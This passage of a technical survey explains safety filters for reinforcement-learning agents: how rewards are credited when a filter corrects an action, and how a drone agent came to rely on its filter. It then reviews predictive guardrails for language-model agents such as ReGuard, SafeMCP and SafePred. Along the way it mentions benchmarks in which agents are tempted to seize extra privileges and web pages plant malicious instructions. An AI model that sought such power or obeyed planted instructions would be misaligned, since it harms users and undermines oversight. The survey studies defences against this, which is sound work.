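Designers often train an agent without a filter and add one only at deployment. The resulting policy suits conditions where every proposed action is executed, so it performs worse once a filter starts to intervene. If the filter stays on throughout training, the agent can adapt to it and also has fewer accidents while it learns. But the learning algorithm must then handle steps where the agent proposed one action and the filter executed another.

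### Which action earned the reward

Suppose the toy car is travelling at speed 3 with 9 free cells ahead, and its reward is the distance it covers. The agent proposes accelerating. The filter rejects this and executes the closest safe action, holding the speed, so the car covers 3 cells and receives a reward of 3. A learning algorithm trains on records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, so the designer has to decide whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one the filter executed.

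Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four options. In the table, the penalty is half the square of the change that the filter made:

| Recorded action | Record in this example | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Accelerating earned 3 | Accelerating is as good as holding the speed |
| Proposed, with a penalty | Accelerating earned 2.5 | Accelerating is slightly worse than holding the speed |
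| Executed | Holding earned 3 | What holding the speed does, but nothing about accelerating |
| Both | Accelerating earned 2.5 and holding earned 3 | Holding the speed is better |

Crediting the proposed action makes the record wrong about the car alone, which would have covered 4 cells if it had accelerated. But the record is right about the car and its filter together, and it suits on-policy algorithms such as PPO. These learn only from actions that the current policy chose, because they make those actions more or less likely according to how well they turned out. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions chosen by something else, so they can treat the filter as an expert and credit the executed action.

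Crediting only the executed action leaves a gap. No record says what happens when the agent proposes accelerating in this state, so its estimated value remains a guess. If the guess is too high, the agent will keep proposing it. Ordinary Q-learning would also pass the error on to earlier states, because it values each state by the best action available there. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version that considers only the actions the filter allows:

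$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a').$$

This requires the filter to check every action in the next state, which is easy with the toy car's three actions but takes a lot of computation for a look-ahead filter with many actions. Masking avoids the mismatch, as does the blocker from Prakash and colleagues, because the executed action is always one that the agent chose.

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the agent safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and a penalty for triggering the filter improved performance further. Their filters checked the next state against a precomputed safe set and did not plan ahead.

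### Treating the filter as part of the environment

An agent whose rewards are credited to the actions it proposes, even when the filter changes them, is in effect learning in a different environment, where pressing the accelerator sometimes only maintains the speed. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not reduce the agent's final performance. They assume a perfect filter, which always executes a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe. An action is safe in this sense if the system can still avoid harm forever afterwards.

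The best achievable return with such a filter is the same as the best return of any safe policy without it:

$$\sup_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}_{\text{filtered}}(s) \;=\; \sup_{\pi\ \text{safe}}\ V^{\pi}(s).$$

The highest return an agent can achieve with the filter on equals the highest return of any safe policy. A safe policy passes through the filter unchanged and keeps its return, so the filter does not lower this maximum. Nor can an agent exceed it, because the filter executes only safe actions, which a safe policy could have chosen itself. The agent can therefore learn to maximize reward alone while the filter enforces safety. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

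The toy car's filter meets this standard at $H=4$ if its predictor is exact and its search is complete. With error margins and a longer horizon, the filter can block safe actions, and the agent can then learn only the best policy that the filter allows. The theorem does not bound the resulting loss in performance.

The theorem also requires the filter to respond to a given state in the same way throughout training. A filter that falls back on a stored plan does not quite meet this requirement, because its response depends on that plan as well as on the state. The filter's response can also change if its designer keeps retraining the predictor.

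### Different proposals with the same result

Even with a perfect filter, the agent may fail to find the best policy. Suppose a car can safely accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, and 0.5 would be best for the task. Whether the agent proposes 2 or 3, the filter executes 1, so the reward and next state are the same. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

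Many algorithms improve a policy by shifting its actions in whichever direction raises the estimated value. The true value is the same for every proposed action between 1 and 3, so an accurate estimate gives the agent no reason to propose a smaller one. Penalising the filter's corrections gives it a reason. If the penalty is half the squared correction, it is 2 for proposing 3 but only 0.5 for proposing 2, which moves the agent's proposals towards the safe range. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the agent can also learn to avoid states where the filter will have to correct it later.

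A designer can instead build the filter into the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. In this example, the executed action is the same for every proposal between 1 and 3, so the calculated slope there is exactly zero. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent has to learn this flat region from data, and an inaccurate estimate of it may still slope in a useful direction.

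Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the updates are also identical. With TD3, whose policy is deterministic, treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. Putting the filter in the policy worked as well once they added either a loss for the distance between proposed and executed actions, as Ju and colleagues did for their quadruped, or a separate network that predicts future penalties. This approach then needed 3 to 12 times the computing time.

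Penalties can also reduce performance. On the pendulum, a large penalty weight made it much worse when the filter was part of the environment. In a navigation task where the shortest route passed close to obstacles, every form of penalty slightly reduced the return of one algorithm, A2C. The tests used precomputed sets of safe states or actions, but aliasing does not depend on how the filter identifies safe actions, so a look-ahead filter that executes the closest safe action will cause it too.

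### A drone that relied on its filter

Suppose the toy car starts from rest with 9 free cells ahead, and its agent proposes accelerating at every step. With an exact filter and $H=4$, the car covers 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 cells and stops at the wall. No safe driver could cover the distance in fewer moves. Without the filter, the same agent crashes on the fourth move. An agent that gets full credit for its proposals has no incentive to learn when to brake, because the filter brakes for it.

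Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, whose multi-step filter reduced chattering, later measured this dependence on a simulated drone. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), they had PPO agents fly a figure of eight that reached slightly beyond the permitted area. The filter made 50 decisions per second and looked 20 steps ahead. They made three changes to training:

- The filter corrected unsafe actions.
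- The agent paid a penalty proportional to the square of each correction.
- Each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. If it found none, they drew another starting state.

The table compares agents that trained with all three changes and agents that trained without a filter. The highest possible return is 250, and the reported returns leave out the penalties:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
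|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, the return of the best-scoring agent fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The agent trained with a penalty weight of 10 kept the same average return, although its return varied much more. It had learned to fly well by itself, but it still broke limits, as did all the other agents. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations. An unchanged average return therefore does not show that an agent is safe without the filter.

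Training with the filter improved the final return by about 7% over training without a filter or penalty, but by only about 2% over the best agent trained with a simple violation penalty. That 2% is small compared with the variation between flights. The filter had a much larger benefit during training, when it almost eliminated violations. The few that remained were possible because the filter could exceed its limits, incurring a penalty, when it found no acceptable plan.

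Filtering actions and starting from safe states also cut the training steps needed to reach a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5. But the look-ahead made each step about five times slower, so reaching that return probably took about twice as long in this simulator. In the more detailed simulator used to prepare agents for real flights, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step. Reducing the number of steps matters more when training takes place on a real machine.

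The researchers then flew a real drone with a 10-step filter, using a linear predictor fitted to flight data. The agent trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 earned 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for an agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. An agent trained with only a violation penalty earned 312, so the penalty alone achieved most of the improvement in flying, at least on this task.

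### Training through a learned filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tested training with a filter that does not simulate future steps. Its safety critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the system does its best to avoid harm from then on:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\right\}.$$

Here $h(s)$ is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation, and $s'$ is the next state. A backup policy learns which action minimizes the harm. Another network then learns to correct the agent's proposals as little as possible while keeping the critic's estimate acceptable. The agent trains with PPO, which credits its proposals with the ordinary reward, without a penalty for corrections.

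The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In one task, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although its reward is highest 2 units away. The other is a driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark. The results are averages over three training runs, and the safety figures for the point cover only starts from which it could stay within its limits:

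| Version | Point: return | Point: safe episodes | Car: return | Car: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Agent trained without the filter's effects | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| No data from the backup policy | −221.6 | 83.9% | 18.2 | 97.7% |
| New agent trained through the finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |

When the agent could not adapt to the filter, the car's return fell by more than half. The drone experiments with a look-ahead filter showed an effect in the same direction, so this finding seems to carry over. The size of the effect does not carry over, and presumably depends on how often the filter overrides an agent that trained without it.

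Safety fell most in the point task when the critic had no data from the backup policy, and it varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic then has to evaluate actions unlike those in its data. If all the training data comes from the filtered agent, it includes little of what happens during a recovery, which is what the critic must estimate. They therefore let the backup policy take over during some training episodes and keep old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe steps.

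A look-ahead filter with a known model does not need this data, but one with a learned predictor may. For example, the shielded agent that He and colleagues used for comparison predicted less accurately than their own agent. A learned predictor can still combine what it learned from separate steps into a sequence that was absent from its training data.

FAITH also worked on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. When the robot had to walk without entering protected areas, 99.95% of episodes were safe with FAITH, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered return. When something pushed it hard, it often fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. Zhang and colleagues showed similar behaviour on a real robot but gave no safety statistics for it. FAITH's critic learns partly from violations, so FAITH does not offer the almost violation-free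 training that the drone agents had.

### A filter that blocks its own data

A very cautious filter can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would justify relaxing the filter. Suppose the toy car is parked with 9 free cells ahead, and its filter allows for half a cell of error per step over 17 steps, or 8.5 cells in total. Staying still passes the test because 8.5 cells fit within the 9 available. Moving one cell and stopping would need 9.5 cells, so the filter rejects it. If the car really slips by only a tenth of a cell per step, the agent can't collect the data to show this, because the filter keeps the car parked.

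Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to loosen the filter gradually. Their system, Dyna-SAuR, uses one learned predictor to train both the filter and the agent:

1. Train an ensemble on the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter in simulation until it passes a test.
3. Train the agent with this filter, using both simulated and real steps, and add the real data to the collection.
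4. Start again with a new ensemble, filter and agent.

The filter must keep the agent out of both unsafe states and states where the ensemble is uncertain. As in UPSi, the region where the predictor is reliable can grow as data accumulate, so the next round's filter can allow more actions. The filter stays fixed within each round, so the agent learns in a stable environment.

The filter also learns by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for every simulated step on which the system remains safe and the prediction reliable. If either condition fails, the simulation ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Another training term discourages unnecessary blocking of actions.

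At run time the filter does not simulate anything. A network draws a straight boundary through the possible actions, and the filter moves a rejected proposal to the closest action on the permitted side. The network's output $u$ sets this boundary as

$$w^\top a \ge b,\qquad w = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2},\qquad b = (2\lVert u\rVert_2-1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

For a car whose only action ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), $u=-0.25$ permits any action up to 0.5, while $u=-0.75$ requires the car to brake at −0.5 or harder. All the look-ahead happens during training, so each decision takes little computation. However, the filter must be retrained to benefit from a better predictor, whereas a filter that plans at run time can use the new predictor immediately.

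Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that has to carry a balanced pole to a distant goal and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs on each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the competing methods. These counts exclude failures while the initial data was being collected. Two of the competing methods had no initial dataset but could practise for the same number of steps before their failures were counted.

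On the cart task, the initial data lay far from the goal. The reliable region grew until the agent could reach the goal, and no run had more than one failure. When the researchers removed the term that discourages unnecessary restrictions, the filter still worked well, but the agent received less reward.

The walker's performance started well but then stopped improving, and its reliable region grew less than the cart's. It did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which limits only average harm, while an agent with a similar predictor but no safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks. Eisele and colleagues regard the difficulty of expanding the reliable region efficiently in systems with many variables as a limitation of their method, and suggest deliberately exploring where new data would improve the predictor most. A look-ahead filter that plans only where its predictor is reliable would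 face the same problem, because it also depends on the agent to collect data at the edge of that region.

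## Look-ahead filters for language-model agents

A large language model becomes an agent when software carries out what it writes. The agent may send an email, run a program or buy something by calling a tool, which is a function the software provides. Developers usually call a safety filter for these agents a guardrail. Many guardrails only classify the agent's text as acceptable or not, but several research groups now build guardrails that predict an action's consequences.

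### Actions made of text

A filter cannot list every possible action of an agent that writes text. Language models produce word fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible ten-token messages. Replacing a rejected action with the closest safe one doesn't work well either, because two commands that differ by one letter can delete different files. The filter has to request another proposal from the agent, write its own action, or limit the agent's tools.

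The designer also has to decide what counts as a step, such as a token or a tool call. A ten-step horizon may cover a whole task if each step is a tool call, but may not reach the end of one message if each step is a token.

For language-model agents, unsafe states are harder to define than a collision. A program can check whether a shopping cart exceeds its budget, but a rule against disclosing confidential information needs interpretation. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, use a language model to check predicted outcomes against written rules. They found that the model sometimes failed to tell real dangers from harmless context, and that vague rules limit such a filter even when its predictions are correct.

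### A guardrail with an open-ended horizon

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) presents a guardrail called ReGuard. When its monitor predicts a future violation, a fallback policy takes over. The monitor and fallback policy both come from one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which the researchers trained further by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

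The designer supplies a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Like FAITH's safety critic, ReGuard rates a situation by the worst moment still to come if the agent does its best to stay safe, which here means the smallest margin:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

Here $z_0$ is the model's internal summary of the text it has seen, since the agent never observes the true state $s$ directly. The minimum covers all future steps, so ReGuard has no fixed $H$. It also doesn't simulate those steps at run time. It learns action values from

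$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\right\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next state and its summary. If $Q$ is positive, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts, favouring text with a high $Q$.

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes training more stable, but it also makes distant harm count for less. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable accident $k$ steps away, then drops to −1 for good. The formula gives $Q = 1-2\gamma^{k-1}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $Q$ is negative for accidents up to 69 steps away and positive beyond that, so even a perfectly trained monitor would allow an action that leads to an unavoidable accident 70 steps later. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 extends this limit.

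In the first test, a language model steered a simulated car around obstacles, choosing between left, right and straight ahead from a written description of the scene. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail do all the driving:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that knows the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
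| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models were not trained on this task and are no longer the strongest available, so the comparison provides little evidence of what a current model could do. It still shows that a small model can learn to recover from danger by experiencing the consequences of its actions.

ReGuard's monitor rejected only 1% of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe, but it flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback policy failed. The monitor overestimated the fallback policy's ability to rescue the car.

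The researchers also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate when guarding another driver, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which has no equivalent for a real car at speed. The researchers also paired this monitor with a recovery policy that had reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when driving alone, but the success rate did not improve substantially because the monitor often detected danger too late for the policy to recover.

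In the third test, on driver assistance, the guardrail gave written advice to another language model that played the driver. The guardrail's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action. The driver reached the goal safely in 64.2% of runs when the guardrail stepped in as needed, compared with 44.9% without it. Another version of the driver responded only to advice that sounded urgent. The guardrail raised its success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, but this driver still failed in 57.1% of runs, even though the guardrail had the correct action.

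### Limiting the tools an agent can acquire

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places the filter on the server that provides the agent's tools. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools and data. An agent can gain new tools as it works, for example by logging in to an administrator account. The researchers worry that agents will acquire more power than a task needs, which would allow a small mistake to do much more damage.

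When the agent requests a tool call, SafeMCP does the following:

1. Predict the state that the call would produce.
2. Classify that state as safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but some available action could cause serious harm.
3. Block the call if the predicted state is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, let the call go ahead and remove the tools that would be dangerous in the new state.

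In one example, an agent creates a cryptocurrency account. SafeMCP predicts that the result will contain the account's private key, so it removes the email tool before the agent's next step. This prevents the agent from emailing the key, but also from sending harmless emails.

The predictor is an 8-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues first trained it to predict the next state and to identify future unsafe steps. They then trained it on 2,000 worked examples and finally used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct safety labels and for removing the right tools.

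They tested SafeMCP on three benchmarks. PowerSeeking Bench, which they built themselves, has 112 tasks that tempt an agent to gain extra privileges. ToolEmu has 144 tasks with unclear instructions or hidden risks. The table gives results without and with the filter:

| Benchmark and agent | Safety | Useful completion |
|---|---|---|
| PowerSeeking Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 37% → 92% | 17% → 35% |
| PowerSeeking Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% → 88% | 13% → 19% |
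| ToolEmu, GPT-4o | 42% → 99% | 25% → 22% |
| ToolEmu, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% → 94% | 54% → 42% |

Useful completion rose on PowerSeeking Bench partly because the benchmark defines it to include accepting a restriction and following an approved procedure. An agent that takes extra privileges therefore fails on both safety and usefulness. On ToolEmu, where the two measures are more separate, the filter made agents much safer but somewhat less useful.

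The third benchmark, AgentHarm, mixes harmful and harmless requests. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP reduced the score for carrying out harmful requests from 0.51 to 0.17, while the score for harmless ones fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

SafeMCP predicts one state ahead and then judges which tools would be dangerous from there, so it considers two actions. The researchers tested versions without some of the training stages but did not vary the look-ahead depth. When they left out the training on how the environment behaves, safety on ToolEmu with GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 80%. Learning to predict the next state therefore seems to help, but the experiment doesn't show whether a longer look-ahead would help more.

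### Delayed harm in software

In the commerce test from Pandya and colleagues, harm always follows within a few steps, because an agent must bring a shopping cart under $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. One cart held seven items costing $469.89 in total. An agent using Llama-3.1-8B first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It had two removals left but could no longer meet the budget, because the cheapest two items it could end up with cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together.

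The limit of five removals also limits how late the harm can occur, so a short look-ahead could cover the whole task. ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, and Llama-3.1-8B met it for five. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence of any difference between them.

Other software tasks have no such limit. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. Similarly, a password stored in a script may do no harm until someone finds it months later.

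The SafePred filter simulates only the next screen. It also writes a general forecast of how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it could cause irreversible problems. If it detects a risk, it sends the agent an explanation and prompts it to revise its action and plan. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a related filter for phone agents, which screens the user's instruction before predicting the consequences of individual actions.

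On OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87% to 99%, and task completion from 22% to 35%. It also increased the average time per task from 79 to 233 seconds. On WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions, SafePred raised rule-following from 54.8% to 97.6%.

The results for delayed harm are less impressive. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks, and report that SafePred completed 35% of them. But 35% of 44 is not a whole number, and 35% is also the completion rate for all 100 tasks. They report 42.9% for the other 56 tasks, which is 24 tasks. That leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks (25%), compared with 10 tasks without any filter.

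With SafePred, agents followed the rules in all 44 long-term tasks, compared with 41 without it, and completed one more task. When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, both results fell back to about the unfiltered level. The forecast may therefore help, but the evidence is a difference of only a few tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

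A designer can instead forbid the cause, as with the badly aimed throw in *Bowling*. A rule against storing passwords in scripts lets a one-step filter catch the problem immediately. But nobody can write such a rule for every way a change to a computer might cause trouble later.

### Predictions on unfamiliar tasks

A language model's training data covers a good deal about how websites and computers behave, so the model can make plausible predictions in situations absent from the training data of a robot's predictor. It is unclear whether these predictions are accurate enough for a safety filter.

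SafeMCP was trained with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, although its training and test tasks were different. Agent-SafetyBench is a better test of how the filter handles unfamiliar tasks because its environments were new to the filter. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP raised the average safety score on this benchmark from 31.2% to 77.6%, while the better of two other guardrails reached 42.8%. In tasks where the agent could make a system unavailable, SafeMCP reached only 48%. Wang and colleagues give no task completion figures for this benchmark.

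In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how predictions change with the horizon. They gave seven language models the beginning of a recorded task and a proposed action, then asked whether a particular step would break a rule. The horizon was up to six steps for office-style workflows and three for simulated household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

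They measured both accuracy and recall, the share of risky steps that a model identified. When few steps are risky, a model can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. If 5 out of 100 steps are risky and a model misses 3 of them but raises no false alarms, its accuracy is 97% but its recall is only 40%. In the workflows, recall often fell after the first step even when accuracy stayed fairly stable. The decline was not always steady, and in some household tests recall recovered at later steps. Asking a model to predict each step in turn did not consistently work better than asking about the later step directly.

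This comes close to the missing experiment on how a learned predictor's horizon affects safety, but it measures predictions without using them to control the agent. The test is also stricter than a filter needs in two ways. A model that predicts a violation at step 3 when it happens at step 4 is marked wrong on both steps, although a filter would have been right to intervene. The model must also predict what the agent will do next, whereas a one-path test only checks whether some safe continuation exists.

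Frequent checks can correct some prediction errors. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to email a door's access history to a property manager called Jason. SafeMCP predicted that a search would find two people with that name who were easy to tell apart, so it left the email tool available. The actual search returned several similar entries with ambiguous addresses. SafeMCP then checked the email itself and blocked it before the agent could send private information to the wrong person. This second check would have come too late if the search itself had caused the harm.

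### Finding a safe alternative

Many software agents, unlike a moving car, can stop and ask the user. An unsent email usually harms nobody, so a filter can often fall back on doing nothing. This fallback leaves the task incomplete, and it doesn't work when a deadline is approaching or the agent is partway through a job such as moving a database.

Zhao and colleagues tested filters that block risky actions and ask the agent for revised ones, checking each revision before execution. The table compares agents without and with this kind of filter. Workflow scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the percentage of household tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety:

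| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Safe household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The filter made all four agents safer in the workflows, though three completed less of their work. It helped only one agent in the household tasks. It used about 6.3 times as many tokens in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. SafeMCP, by contrast, cut spending in ToolEmu from $2.42 to $1.50 because agents took fewer steps.

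Making the predictions optional worked less well in the workflows. Two agents became slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The agents consulted the predictor in only 25% to 47% of the tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the predictions to test whether agents used them. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the workflow safety score by 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5 points. They take this as a sign that safety gains need not come from a valid prediction. But the filter kept its original judgement of whether each action was risky, so it could still block dangerous actions without a useful explanation. The agent mainly lost information that could have helped it find a better action.

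Reversing the risk judgements as well raised the safety score to 90.1 but lowered the completion score to 13.7. The agent scored well on safety largely because it got so little done.

In another version, the filter ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment instead of predicting the result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the learned predictor. Knowing the next step exactly did not prevent later violations, perhaps because some actions cause trouble only after several steps. The safety checks may also have missed some immediate violations.

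The filter can also suggest an alternative that the agent cannot carry out. In one household task, an agent tried to follow the filter's advice for pouring water safely, but the environment did not allow it. The agent then went back to pouring.

Wang and colleagues argue that a safe action always exists unless the agent is already in an unsafe state, which they define to include any state where every action is certain to lead to failure. Their argument doesn't hold when outcomes are uncertain. If every available action has a 50% chance of causing irreversible damage, the state is not unsafe by their definition, but no action is safe.
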